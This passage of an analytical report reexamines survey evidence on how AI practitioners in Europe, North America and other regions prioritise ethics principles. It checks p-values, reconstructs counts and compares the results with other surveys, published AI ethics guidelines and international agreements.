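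Eight of the nine analysts in Europe named privacy, compared with three of the eight in other regions. Those 11 answers could be distributed among the 17 analysts in 12,376 ways, and 504 of them give the observed split. Another 28 have all nine European analysts naming privacy. In the opposite direction, 84 have only three Europeans naming it, a result at least as unlikely as the observed one. These 616 arrangements out of 12,376 give a p-value of 0.0498.

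| Comparison | Shares | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: Europe and other regions | 8 of 9 and 3 of 8 | 0.05 |
| Privacy: North America and other regions | 10 of 15 and 3 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Privacy: Europe and North America | 8 of 9 and 10 of 15 | 0.35 |
| Privacy: Europe with North America, and other regions | 18 of 24 and 3 of 8 | 0.09 |
| Privacy: all three groups at once | as above | 0.09 |
| Transparency: Europe with North America, and other regions | 13 of 24 and 2 of 8 | 0.23 |

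Only the gap between Europe and the other regions meets the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and it barely does. If four analysts outside Europe and North America had chosen privacy instead of three, the p-value would be 0.13, and if only two had, 0.015. The result therefore depends on one person's choice, in a group whose count we have to infer from a rank.

The survey also covers nine principles and three regions, which allows 27 comparisons between pairs of regions. At least one p-value would quite often fall below 0.05 by chance. The p-value for this gap is far above Baldwin and colleagues' stricter threshold of about 0.003.

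The small groups make it just as hard to conclude that the regions are alike. Even if the true shares were 89% in Europe and 38% elsewhere, samples of nine and eight analysts would fail to detect that large difference about four times in ten. A survey would need between 40 and 50 analysts in each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between North America and the other regions.

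The analysts' ranking is therefore a reasonable basis for a hypothesis, especially about European analysts and privacy. But it gives little evidence that North American analysts differ from those elsewhere, and the CCPA can be part of the legal explanation only if they do.

### Everyone with experience of developing AI

The larger sample provides a check on the analysts' answers. Baldwin and colleagues asked all participants with AI development experience whether they consider each principle in their work. Privacy ranked first, transparency second and democracy last.

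Europeans considered privacy more than people elsewhere did, which agrees with the analysts' ranking. Baldwin and colleagues say they expected this because the GDPR regulates privacy. But Europeans also considered democracy more, which is the reverse of the ranking.

These two findings about democracy can both be true, because one concerns priorities and the other practice, and because the eight analysts may differ from the developers, managers and testers. But the survey does not show that AI developers outside Europe and North America care more about democracy, and the larger group's answers give some support to the opposite conclusion.

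People may also have had different things in mind when they chose democracy. One analyst, when asked about the risks AI poses to democracy, mentioned "AI powered mass surveillance infringing on peoples rights of privacy", so for this person choosing democracy was partly about privacy. Many others saw no connection between democracy and their work. Of the participants with AI experience who answered this question, 44.6% said there were no risks to democracy, compared with 26.5% for privacy.

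Analysts were also the least likely to say they apply the principles. Of those with AI experience, 75% said they consider the principles at least occasionally, compared with 85.4% of developers and more than 90% of managers and testers. Eight of the 34 analysts who answered the question about requirements documents rarely or never include ethics in them, and ten of 34 thought ethics requirements hinder a project. Some analysts who contributed to the regional ranking may therefore rarely act on the priorities they chose.

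### Familiarity with principles and with laws

Among participants with AI experience, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, 89.3% with transparency and 75.7% with democracy. The regional pattern for familiarity was different again, with Europeans reporting the lowest average for every principle except privacy, where they matched the North Americans.

If European law had made people more familiar with the principles it covers, Europeans should also have been familiar with transparency, which the GDPR had required for six years. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the AI Act might make Europeans more cautious about implementing the principles. That could be true, but if the legal explanation allows laws to make people either more cautious or more confident, it doesn't predict much about familiarity.

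Self-ratings may be part of the reason. An analyst who has had two days of GDPR training has learned how much she doesn't know, and may rate herself three out of five when an untrained colleague rates himself four. People in different countries also differ in how readily they choose the top of a scale. Either effect could put a region at the bottom even if its staff know as much as those elsewhere.

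Baldwin and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether the regions differed by more than chance. The test ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than another's. For average familiarity with the principles among people with AI experience, the p-value for location was 0.0102, which is below 0.05 but above their stricter threshold. Among people without AI experience, it was 0.0523. Gender was the only characteristic to pass the stricter threshold, with a p-value of 0.0003. Women reported greater familiarity than men with every principle.

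Regions differed more clearly in their familiarity with laws and official guidance. Europeans were more familiar with the AI Act than respondents from any other region, while North Americans were the most familiar with every other initiative on the list, including two from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The p-value for location was 0.0003, below the stricter threshold.

Each group knew its own government's documents best, which is the survey's best evidence that a region's rules affect the people who work there. But this is evidence only of awareness. Someone can know that the AI Act exists without ranking transparency above fairness because of it, and the survey doesn't show how often awareness changes people's priorities.

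These tests also compare people by one characteristic at a time. If the European group included more men, or more staff of companies with over 100 employees (who reported low familiarity), it would look less familiar with the principles even if location made no difference. Comparing people of the same gender, with the same job and company size, would show how much of the regional gap remains.

### Regional differences in reducing risk

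The survey also asked people in each role what they or their companies do about ethical risks. These questions are closer to practice than the ranking. The table shows the answers that Baldwin and colleagues highlighted in each region.

| Role and question | North America | EU+EEA+UK | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers: what the company does to promote AI ethics | Ethics committee, 57.14% | Ethics guidelines, 63.64% | Regular audits, 86.7%; staff training, 73.3%; outside experts, 73.3% |
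| Developers: how they reduce bias | Regular data cleaning, 47.22%; bias audits and testing, 43.06% | User feedback, 55.26%; examining vulnerable groups, 43.06% | Diverse training data, 58.62%; bias audits and testing |
| Researchers: where they look for guidance | Academic literature, 77.78%; workshops and conferences, 55.56% | Institutional guidelines, 60% | Institutional guidelines, 87.5% |

Baldwin and colleagues conclude that North Americans are more comfortable with technical solutions, while Europeans are more open to policies based on regulation and to involving the people affected. The developers' answers only modestly support this. In North America, 43.06% of developers chose bias audits and testing, slightly less than the 44.2% of developers overall. Data cleaning was a little more popular in North America than overall, at 47.22% against 43.48%.

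One of the European figures, 43.06%, also looks wrong. The developers' percentages fit groups of 72 in North America, 38 in Europe and 29 elsewhere, which add up to the 139 developers who answered a related question. Sixteen people out of 38 would be 42.11% and seventeen would be 44.74%, so no whole number gives 43.06%. The same figure is given for bias audits among North American developers, where it fits 31 out of 72, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The other European figure, 55.26% for user feedback, fits 21 out of 38.

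The managers' answers show a much larger regional gap, and it runs against the idea that stricter laws produce more checking. The percentages for managers outside Europe and North America fit a group of 15, of whom 13 said their companies regularly audit AI systems for ethics. Across all regions, 31 of 60 managers said so, which leaves 18 of about 45 in Europe and North America, or roughly 40%. The same exact test as before gives a p-value of about 0.002. This p-value also relies on reconstructed counts, and it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the test was applied to the most striking of several answers.

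Privacy and AI laws don't obviously explain this difference. Perhaps the companies outside Europe and North America worked for demanding foreign clients, or more of them were in sectors such as finance where audits are routine. These managers may also have been more willing to tick options in the survey, since they also chose training and outside experts more often than managers overall.

The percentages for researchers are consistent with groups of nine people in North America, five in Europe and eight elsewhere. If one of the five Europeans had chosen differently, that region's figures would have changed by 20 percentage points, so the group is too small to support conclusions about how European researchers work.

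### The law in the respondents' own words

Some participants connected their work to particular laws. A tester explained the company's risk assessments by saying, "We need to comply with EU laws." A security specialist said the team follows the main recommendations of the GDPR, and several developers mentioned regulations when describing how they write code or protect democracy. These comments show that the law directly affects some practitioners' work, but they don't show how common this is or whether it changes how people rank the principles.

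Other answers suggest that many practitioners see privacy mainly as a technical problem. When asked how they keep stored data safe, participants whose systems use personal data most often mentioned encryption and access control. Fewer mentioned following privacy regulations and standards. But a developer may encrypt data because the GDPR requires security, without thinking of the GDPR when she answers.

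Privacy law may hardly matter for many projects. When asked whether their AI systems use personal data for training or testing, 43.81% of respondents said yes, 35.4% said no and 13.72% weren't sure. If the legal explanation is right, people whose systems use no personal data should give privacy a lower priority than people whose systems do. Comparing these two groups within Europe would test this better than comparing continents.

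When Baldwin and colleagues asked managers who is responsible for ensuring that people follow the principles, 63.93% chose the development team and the same share chose upper management. Fewer than half (42.62%) chose the legal and compliance department. Any influence the law has on the development team may therefore often come through company policy.

Participants were mostly positive about regulation. About two-thirds expected it to have at least a somewhat positive effect on technology in their field, and about 10% expected a negative one. A quarter said existing initiatives have a negative effect on their work, and their main worries included innovation and compliance costs. Whether people approve of a law or resent it might affect whether they adopt its priorities as their own or comply but rank something else first.

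All these results are self-reported, and Baldwin and colleagues warn that participants may misremember what they do or give answers that make them look good. One AI researcher admitted to the second problem when asked about the ethics statements that accompany research papers, writing, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences".

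## Other surveys of practitioners and companies

Baldwin and colleagues' regional ranking is based on about 32 requirements analysts, so it is worth checking against other surveys. Privacy ranks near the top in most of them, but few compare regions. In the largest survey that does, companies in North America were less concerned about privacy than companies in Europe or Asia. Among the analysts, by contrast, privacy ranked first in both Europe and North America and third elsewhere.

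### Practitioners across several continents

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and "lawmakers" (mostly legal professionals) in 20 countries. The survey ran from September 2021 to April 2022 and was offered in both English and Chinese so that language wouldn't exclude most of China's software industry. Participants rated how much they agreed with each of 21 principles. Transparency had the most support (77.8%), followed by accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%).

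Privacy does slightly worse among the practitioners alone. Of the 52 practitioners the paper lists, all supported transparency, 45 supported sustainability and 43 supported privacy. Six principles had more support than privacy, but five of them led it by only one or two people. Explainability, the least popular of the 21 principles, still had 38 supporters. Most of the counts are so close that only transparency's first place means much.

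The group sizes are also unclear. The paper's 52 practitioners and 29 lawmakers add up to 81 people, not 99. If the missing 18 were practitioners, privacy's share among practitioners would fall from 83% to 61%, but its rank would stay the same.

Khan and colleagues suggest that privacy has become more important as more AI systems go online, and note that many countries are passing data protection laws. Yet 69.7% of their participants said a lack of legal frameworks was an obstacle to AI ethics, the same share that supported privacy. The lawmakers, who presumably knew privacy law best, put transparency, accountability, sustainability and human dignity ahead of privacy, so knowing the law evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will put privacy first.

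The survey behind *Ethics in the Age of AI* had a better mix of regions for this question. Of its 100 practitioners, 30 lived in Europe, 28 in Africa, 18 in North America, 12 in Asia, nine in Oceania and three in South America. Seventy-one had at most two years' experience of developing AI. The researchers asked participants which of Australia's eight official AI ethics principles they were aware of, and let them choose as many as they liked.

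The published figure for privacy, 18.03%, looks low because it is a share of all ticks rather than of practitioners. The percentages fit a total of 355 ticks, so 64 of the 100 practitioners ticked privacy. The option "all" got 12 ticks. Reliability and safety got 53, as did human-centred values. Transparency got 42 and ranked sixth out of eight, although it ranked first in Khan and colleagues' survey.

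These answers measure familiarity, so they should be compared with Baldwin and colleagues' familiarity results. Privacy came first in both surveys, even though one had a much larger share of African respondents. But the ranking in *Ethics in the Age of AI* combines all regions, so it can't show differences between them.

The practitioners also reported how they had learned about AI ethics. By the same conversion from ticks to people, 63 chose workplace rules and policies and 54 chose the news and media. The researchers didn't offer law as an option. The workplace answers fit the employer explanation, but they would also fit if law influenced practitioners indirectly through company policy.

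### Differences within Europe

Comparing countries that share the GDPR can reveal differences that privacy law can't easily explain. Eryilmaz (2026) surveyed 127 people in ten European countries and Türkiye in November 2024 for *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*. She recruited them through CEPIS, an umbrella body for Europe's professional computing societies. More than half were aged 18 to 24, and 36.6% worked in technology. Most of the others worked in fields such as education and finance.

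Eryilmaz asked participants to rate their agreement with 12 statements about AI, not to rank principles. Only one statement directly mentioned privacy. It said that AI balances accessibility and transparency with privacy and security, and 28.3% agreed while 28.3% disagreed. These answers can't show how highly anyone ranks privacy, because a person who disagrees might care a great deal about it and think that AI systems protect it badly.

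Participants in Italy and Türkiye agreed with this statement most, and those in Germany and England agreed least. The statement isn't among the five for which Eryilmaz reports significant differences between countries, and with an average of fewer than 12 people per country, differences like this can easily arise by chance. If the difference between Italy and Germany is real, it suggests that something besides the text of the law shapes opinions about privacy, because the GDPR applies in both countries.

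The same problem affects her effect sizes. The largest country difference was on whether AI damages people's emotional experience, where country accounted for 12.5% of the variation in answers. Even dividing 127 people into 11 groups at random would account for about 8% of the variation on average.

Software developers agreed most that organisations use AI data fairly and legally, while data scientists and AI ethics specialists were the most sceptical. Eryilmaz lists this difference as significant. The country samples may be too small to show the full effect of job roles, but a different mix of jobs in each sample could account for some of the differences between countries.

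### Large companies in Europe, Asia and North America

Surveys of companies have much larger samples, but their respondents usually manage AI development rather than do it. *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, reports answers from 1,000 organisations in about 20 countries. Researchers at Stanford and the consulting firm Accenture collected the answers in February and March 2024. The respondents were senior executives, such as chief technology officers, chief data scientists and heads of legal departments, at companies with annual revenue of at least about $500 million.

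The researchers listed 13 risks and let executives tick as many as were relevant to their company's current and future AI systems. Privacy and data governance came first with 51%, followed by security with 47%, reliability with 45% and transparency with 44%. Only 29% ticked discrimination and 26% ticked accountability.

The paper doesn't show which risks companies in each region chose, but Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which uses the same survey, does. The regional percentages below are from a chart that the technology news site New Atlas reproduced. The last column is a calculation that adjusts for how many risks companies in each region selected.

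| Region | Ticked privacy | Average number of risks ticked | Privacy's share of all ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 56% | 4.32 | 13% |
| Asia | 55% | 4.99 | 11% |
| North America | 42% | 4.19 | 10% |

The gap between Europe and North America is probably not due to chance. If the survey sampled 100 companies in each region, the p-value would be just under 0.05, and with 200 in each it would be about 0.005. Asia's lead over North America is less clear, because Asian companies ticked more risks of every kind. After adjustment for this, privacy made up only a slightly larger share of Asian companies' concerns than of North American companies'.

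This order fits part of the legal explanation. Europe has the GDPR, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. The questionnaire covered four Asian countries, of which China, Japan and Singapore had a general privacy law in force in early 2024 and India did not. Laws could therefore help explain Asian executives' concern about privacy, which would be surprising if privacy were expected to come first only in Europe and North America.

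But the low North American figure is harder to explain by privacy law because these companies are so large. A company with $500 million in revenue is far above the CCPA's revenue threshold, so the CCPA probably covers most of the American companies that sell to Californian consumers. Many presumably also have European customers, and must follow the GDPR for those customers' data. If legal coverage were enough to make privacy a priority, large American companies should be nearly as concerned about it as European ones. Perhaps the GDPR's large potential fines explain the gap.

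If privacy laws explain the differences, Indian companies should have ticked privacy less often than companies in Singapore or Japan, because India's new privacy law wasn't yet in force. Testing this would mean leaving out Indian companies with many European clients, which is difficult in a sample of large firms.

The sample also excluded companies that saw no relevant AI risks and expected no AI regulation within five years. If such companies were more common in some regions, excluding them would have hidden part of the regional difference. Reuel and colleagues also warn that culture may influence answers and that executives may respond in ways that make their companies look responsible.

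### Regulation and company practice

When the executives described how their companies viewed responsible AI, 49.3% called it a way to increase revenue from AI, 43% a way to improve reputation and trust, and 28.8% a matter of regulatory compliance and law. They could choose several answers, but most didn't choose the legal one, so clients could also have considerable influence on how companies approach responsible AI.

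Reuel and colleagues also asked when the companies expected to face AI-specific regulation or legal liability. About 22% said they already did, 45% expected it within three years, 9% within five years, and 22% didn't expect it. The researchers compared these answers with two maturity scores from 0 to 100. One measures company-wide arrangements, such as training and risk management, and the other measures how many specific safeguards are fully in use.

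They conclude that companies more exposed to regulation had less mature practices, but their own figures suggest the opposite. They seem to have numbered the answers in questionnaire order, from 1 for "already subject" to 5 for "unsure". This numbering gives an average of 2.34, which is within the range of 2.33 to 2.35 implied by the published regression results. If they did use this numbering, a higher number generally means less exposure, so the negative relationship means that regulated companies had more mature practices.

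On this reading, companies already facing AI regulation scored about six points higher for company-wide arrangements and about seven points higher for safeguards than companies that expected none. This is some of the better survey evidence that regulated companies tend to have stronger AI practices, but it doesn't show that regulation caused the difference. Banks and hospitals, for example, might have had careful risk management long before anyone regulated their AI systems.

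Concern about a risk also doesn't guarantee action. Companies that ticked privacy as a risk scored slightly lower on company-wide arrangements than companies that didn't, and almost the same on safeguards. Perhaps the weaker companies ticked privacy because they knew they had a problem.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has more recent figures from a survey of business leaders that Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey ran in 2024 and 2025. The first round, which left out China, covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*.

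In 2025, 54% of the leaders considered personal privacy a relevant AI risk, down from 60% a year earlier. It ranked fourth, behind inaccuracy (74%), cybersecurity (72%) and regulatory compliance (63%). Only 44% said their organisations were actively reducing privacy risks. The share citing inaccuracy rose 14 points in one year, which shows how quickly leaders' concerns can change without any new privacy law. Leaders may have seen more AI systems make mistakes.

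The survey compares how mature companies' practices were, on a scale from 1 to 4, but doesn't show which risks each region considered relevant.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific, without China | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| North America | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Latin America | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Europe improved more than North America while companies were preparing for the AI Act, but Asia-Pacific improved just as much and stayed ahead, and Latin America improved more. If EU law were the main reason for companies to improve, Europe should have led and improved fastest. The regional pattern agrees with one of Baldwin and colleagues' more surprising results, that managers outside Europe and North America were the most likely to report regular ethics audits. Both results rely on what managers say about their own companies, so they could also reflect managers in some regions being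 more willing to answer favourably.

### Laws that companies name as influences

Stanford HAI and McKinsey also asked which laws and standards influenced organisations' decisions about responsible AI. The answers are more direct evidence on whether laws explain the differences than a list of risks is, because companies name the laws themselves.

| Law or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
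| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Not offered | 36% |
| AI Risk Management Framework from NIST | Not offered | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | 17% | 12% |

The GDPR was the most common answer in both years, ahead of a law written specifically for AI. Unless Europeans made up most of the sample, some of the companies that named it must have been based elsewhere, which fits the law's reach beyond the EU. But the published answers aren't split by region, so it's unclear whether European companies named the GDPR more often than others. The CCPA wasn't on the list, so this survey can't support the legal explanation for North America.

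The share of companies reporting no influence fell from 17% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, but some or all of the fall could come from the longer list of answers in 2025. A company that followed only the NIST framework had to choose "none" or "other" in 2024, and could choose the framework itself in 2025. The fall therefore may not mean that regulation is becoming more important. The GDPR's decline of about five points could also come from a change in which companies took part.

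A company can name a law as an influence even if the law didn't change its priorities. Suppose an insurer in Madrid made privacy its top priority in 2015, after it lost thousands of customers because of a data leak. In 2018 the GDPR required it to carry out impact assessments and rewrite its privacy notices. Its managers would be right to name the GDPR as an influence, since it changed their procedures, but privacy was already their top priority.

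Surveys can understate the effect of a law as well as overstate it. In the earlier example, Wanjiru's company in Nairobi removes photographs from job applications because a German client's contract requires it. Her manager might not name the GDPR in a survey, even though the company's requirements would be different without that law.

Some companies may also name a rule that no longer applies. The share influenced by a US executive order on AI rose slightly in 2025, although President Trump revoked President Biden's order in January of that year. Some respondents may have meant a newer order. Others may have kept procedures they introduced under Biden's order, in which case it still influenced them even though they no longer had to comply with it.

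Companies may be giving more responsibility for AI to staff who deal with regulation. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, 19% of organisations gave their risk and compliance staff primary responsibility for AI governance, up from 13% a year earlier. Only 6% gave it to legal departments. Developers who get their rules from a compliance or security team may not know which law a rule came from.

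### Where privacy ranks in each survey

The table compares these surveys with Baldwin and colleagues' ranking. The years are those in which people answered.

| Survey | What people did | Europe | North America | Other regions | All regions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, 2024 | About 32 analysts chose the principles they prioritise | First | First | Third | No rank given |
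| Khan and colleagues, 2021–22 | 99 practitioners and lawmakers rated 21 principles | Not split | Not split | Not split | Third |
| *Ethics in the Age of AI*, 2022–23 | 100 practitioners ticked the principles they knew | Not split | Not split | Not split | First |
| Eryilmaz, 2024 | 127 people rated statements about AI | Not ranked | Not included | Not ranked (Türkiye only) | Not ranked |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | Executives at 1,000 organisations ticked relevant risks | 56% | 42% | 55% in Asia | First |
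| Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 2025 | Business leaders ticked relevant risks | Not split | Not split | Not split | Fourth |

Only two of the surveys allow a regional comparison of privacy. In one, North American analysts resembled the Europeans, whereas in the other, North American executives were less concerned about privacy than either the Europeans or the Asians. Respondents from other regions were mostly Africans and Latin Americans in the first survey, but large Asian companies in the second. Europeans emphasised privacy most in both surveys, so the evidence for a strong emphasis on it is better for Europe than for North America.

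These surveys provide even less evidence on the other half of the regional ranking, the high priority given to democracy and harm prevention outside Europe and North America. Khan and colleagues did not include democracy in their list, and neither did *Ethics in the Age of AI*. Reuel and colleagues came closest, with a broad category of societal risks that covered threats to political stability and national security. Of the companies they surveyed, 33% selected it. In the 2025 survey of business leaders, political stability came last of 15 risks, with 4%. Business leaders may see it as a matter for governments, even if they value democracy as citizens.

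Harm prevention has more support, but the surveys list its parts under different names. Practitioners in *Ethics in the Age of AI* put reliability and safety joint second. Security and reliability were the second and third most common risks in Reuel and colleagues' survey. A single "harm prevention" category that combined them might well rank above privacy.

### How the question changes the order

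Part of the disagreement between surveys comes from the way they ask the question. A made-up group of ten developers shows how this happens. Each rates three principles from 1 to 5:

| Developers | Privacy | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Three people | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Four people | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A survey with a rating scale would report the average scores: 4.1 for fairness, 4.0 for transparency and 3.8 for privacy. Fairness wins.

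Suppose the same ten people tick every principle on a list that is important to them, meaning those they would rate 4 or 5. All ten tick transparency, seven tick fairness and six tick privacy, so transparency ranks first.

If instead they have to name a single top principle, six choose privacy, four choose fairness and nobody chooses transparency. Privacy now comes first, even though it came last under both of the other methods and nobody's views have changed. Rating scales take account of how strongly everyone feels, including the four who care little about privacy. Tick-all lists favour principles that nearly everyone finds acceptable, while forced choices favour principles with devoted supporters.

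Transparency may have come first in Khan and colleagues' survey partly because they used a rating scale. Participants could approve of every principle, and most approved of most of them. A forced ranking makes people choose between principles, which is closer to what happens on a project with a deadline. However, it doesn't show how much more important they consider one principle than another. An analyst who thinks privacy is slightly more important than fairness gives the same ranking as one who thinks fairness is a waste of time.

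The wording and length of the list also matter. Khan and colleagues listed privacy and data security separately, and also separated transparency, explainability and interpretability. The list in *Ethics in the Age of AI* combined "privacy protection and security" in a single option, which someone could tick because they worry about hackers. Reuel and colleagues gave data leaks and unauthorised use of data as examples of privacy risks. People with different concerns can choose the same broad option, and both surveys in which privacy came first overall defined it broadly.

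Other options in a survey can draw responses away from privacy. Business leaders in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey could select "regulatory compliance" as a separate risk. A manager whose main worry is a GDPR fine might choose that and leave privacy blank, so strong pressure from privacy law could lower privacy's rank.

Companies' answers also depend on whether the question is about risks or obstacles. Reuel and colleagues asked the same executives to rank their three greatest barriers to using generative AI. The technology's own risks, such as false output or misuse, were in the top three for 43% of them, data and privacy concerns for 39%, and regulation for 34%. Privacy had come first when the executives ticked relevant risks, but the two questions offered different options, so ranking alone doesn't explain the change.

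None of this would create a regional gap if people everywhere used the questions in the same way, but they don't seem to. Asian executives ticked 4.99 risks on average and North Americans 4.19. When people in one region tick more items on a tick-all list, they appear to care more about almost everything. The same happens on a rating scale when they readily choose "strongly agree". Asking everyone to divide 100 points between the principles would remove this difference, because nobody could give more to privacy without giving less to something else.

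## Published AI ethics guidelines by region, and whether any principle is universal

The surveys barely test half of the regional ranking, namely the high priority that analysts outside Europe and North America gave to democracy and harm prevention. Published AI ethics guidelines are another source of evidence on regional priorities. They avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because nobody can inflate the results by ticking more boxes, and other researchers can count the same texts again. But a guideline shows what an organisation will commit to in public, and its developers may never have read it.

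In interpreting this half of the ranking, Baldwin and colleagues suggest that democracy, the rule of law and harm prevention align more with universal standards than with regional regulation. Guidelines and international agreements are also relevant to this interpretation.

### How researchers chose the documents

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 guidelines from 37 countries. The team started with two online collections, removed duplicates and searched the web for more guidelines. Members each read a share and recorded the principles they found, which the team later grouped into 17 categories. One person then rechecked all 200 guidelines.

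The team could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, which helps explain why the sample has 58 documents from the United States and 24 from the United Kingdom but only 11 from China and one from India. It has seven from Latin America and one from Africa. The small samples from these two regions matter most here because nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents from "other regions" were in Africa or Latin America. Corrêa and colleagues point to African research papers on AI ethics, which their search for guidelines did not cover, and do not conclude that Africans ignore the subject.

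*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) covers 100 reports and websites published between 2016 and 2022, chosen from more than 350. Tidjon and Khomh wanted recent documents from officially recognised institutions on every inhabited continent. They searched the stated principles for keywords such as "transparency" and "safety", and found 521 occurrences across 29 places, including 167 in the United States. South Africa is the only African country on the list, and its principles come from a single research institute. The list also has separate entries for Amsterdam and the Netherlands.

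Voluntary guidelines are easy to publish, so it is useful to compare them with actual rules. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, studied 11 AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. Working paragraph by paragraph, they labelled every provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement and matched each type to one of the OECD's five AI principles. This gives the share of each jurisdiction's requirements that serves each principle, but no separate figure for privacy or democracy, because neither has its own OECD principle.

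### Privacy and transparency in the guidelines

Privacy appears in 137 of Corrêa and colleagues' 200 documents (68.5%). Transparency was the most common principle, ahead of a category for reliability, safety and security, which appears in 78%. In both Europe and North America, the five most common principles were these three plus fairness and accountability. In Asia, a category for doing good and avoiding harm came fifth, at 74%, and accountability came sixth. Privacy ranked above both, so it must appear in at least 74% of the Asian documents, a higher share than in the whole sample.

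Tidjon and Khomh's results also give little sign that Europe places special emphasis on privacy. The table shows the number of places where they found each principle.

| Principle | Europe (14 places) | Asia (8 places) | South America (2 countries) | Africa (1 country) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Privacy | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Privacy appears in six of the eight Asian places but only six of the 14 European ones. With so few places, a gap this large could easily be due to chance (the exact test used earlier gives a p-value of about 0.2). Still, if the GDPR made privacy the first concern of European organisations, their guidelines should show at least a small lead over Asian ones.

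Strong privacy law might make guidelines less likely to mention privacy. A German company's lawyers may see no point in voluntarily promising what the GDPR already requires. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reflects similar reasoning, as it complements the organisation's existing privacy standards and focuses on issues specific to AI. Guidelines may therefore omit a principle because their writers thought other rules already covered it.

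The dates of the guidelines fit poorly with the legal explanation in North America. About 65% of the documents Corrêa and colleagues reviewed appeared between 2017 and 2019, before the CCPA took effect, and the newest date from 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. Yet the North American guidelines already had the same top five principles as the European ones. Some American companies were preparing for the GDPR in those years, which could explain part of the similarity, but non-profit organisations, which had less reason to worry about the GDPR, wrote about a quarter of the North American documents.

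Corrêa and colleagues also tracked the most common principles over time. Accountability led in 2017 and transparency in 2018. The GDPR began to apply in 2018, so if law explained the change, we would expect privacy to rise, although the GDPR also requires transparency. The researchers suggest that scandals may have shifted attention instead. They mention the 2016 finding that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and the first death caused by a self-driving Uber car. The Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used people's Facebook data without consent, also happened in 2018. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the Cambridge Analytica affair was about privacy, which was not the leading principle that year.

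These figures depend heavily on which documents researchers include. Corrêa and colleagues list three earlier counts, in which privacy appears in 56% of 84 guidelines (Jobin and colleagues), 77% of 21 (Hagendorff) and 97% of 36 (Fjeld and colleagues). A regional gap of ten percentage points is small compared with the differences between these counts.

The rulebooks differ most clearly by region on transparency, but in the opposite direction from the survey. Transparency requirements took up the largest share of the rules outside the EU, the United States and China, at over 25%. In the survey, only two of the eight analysts from other regions prioritised transparency. However, Fritz and Giardini's group of smaller economies includes Canada, which the survey counted as North American, and no African country.

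### Harm prevention and democracy in the guidelines

Asian guidelines seem to put more emphasis on harm prevention. The percentages published by Corrêa and colleagues are consistent with 17 of 23 Asian documents being in the category for doing good and avoiding harm, compared with 20 of 58 American ones. An exact test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.003, but it is one of many differences that could have been picked out.

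This partly supports the idea that priorities outside Europe and North America lean towards harm prevention, but the evidence comes from Asia, where only 16 of the survey's respondents worked. The type of organisation could also explain part of the difference. Companies produced the largest share of the North American documents, while academic institutions produced five of the 11 Chinese ones. Companies worldwide mostly wrote about reliability, which appeared in 87.5% of their documents and is a separate category from safety. The survey's "harm prevention" combines the two, and both are in the top five on all three continents. Safety also makes up about 20% of the requirements in the rulebooks of every jurisdiction.

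Democracy is a much less common principle, even though Corrêa and colleagues grouped it with personal freedom, autonomy and "technological sovereignty", a country's ability to supply its own technology. A guideline that called only for a national AI industry could therefore count. The category appears in 38% of the American documents, where it ranks sixth, and it ranks no higher than eighth in the British ones.

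Tidjon and Khomh included democracy among their 33 keywords but had none for the rule of law. They identified 11 "global" principles, which appear often and on most continents. These include privacy, transparency, safety and human rights, but not democracy. They found democracy in Chile's principles and in the Montréal Declaration, a Canadian university's guidelines.

These collections don't show a particular commitment to democracy in AI outside Europe and North America, but they contain too little material from Africa and Latin America to be likely to show one. Corrêa and colleagues had only eight documents from those two regions, which also accounted for just 20 of Tidjon and Khomh's 521 keyword occurrences (ten from Colombia, six from South Africa and four from Chile).

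### Three international texts

The best candidates for universal standards are three agreements between governments. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The OECD adopted its own recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The third is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU.

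| | UNESCO Recommendation | OECD Recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | All 193 member states in 2021 | 42 governments in 2019, 46 by July 2021 | 21 signatories, one ratification |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Binding on its parties once in force |
| Democracy and rule of law | In the text, but not among the ten principles | Named in the second of five principles | In the title and a general obligation |
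| Harm prevention | First principle, on proportionality and doing no harm | Fourth principle, on robustness, security and safety | Principles on reliability and safe innovation; duty to manage risks |
| Privacy | A separate principle | Named in the second principle | A separate principle |
| Transparency | Shares a principle with explainability | Third principle | Shares a principle with oversight |

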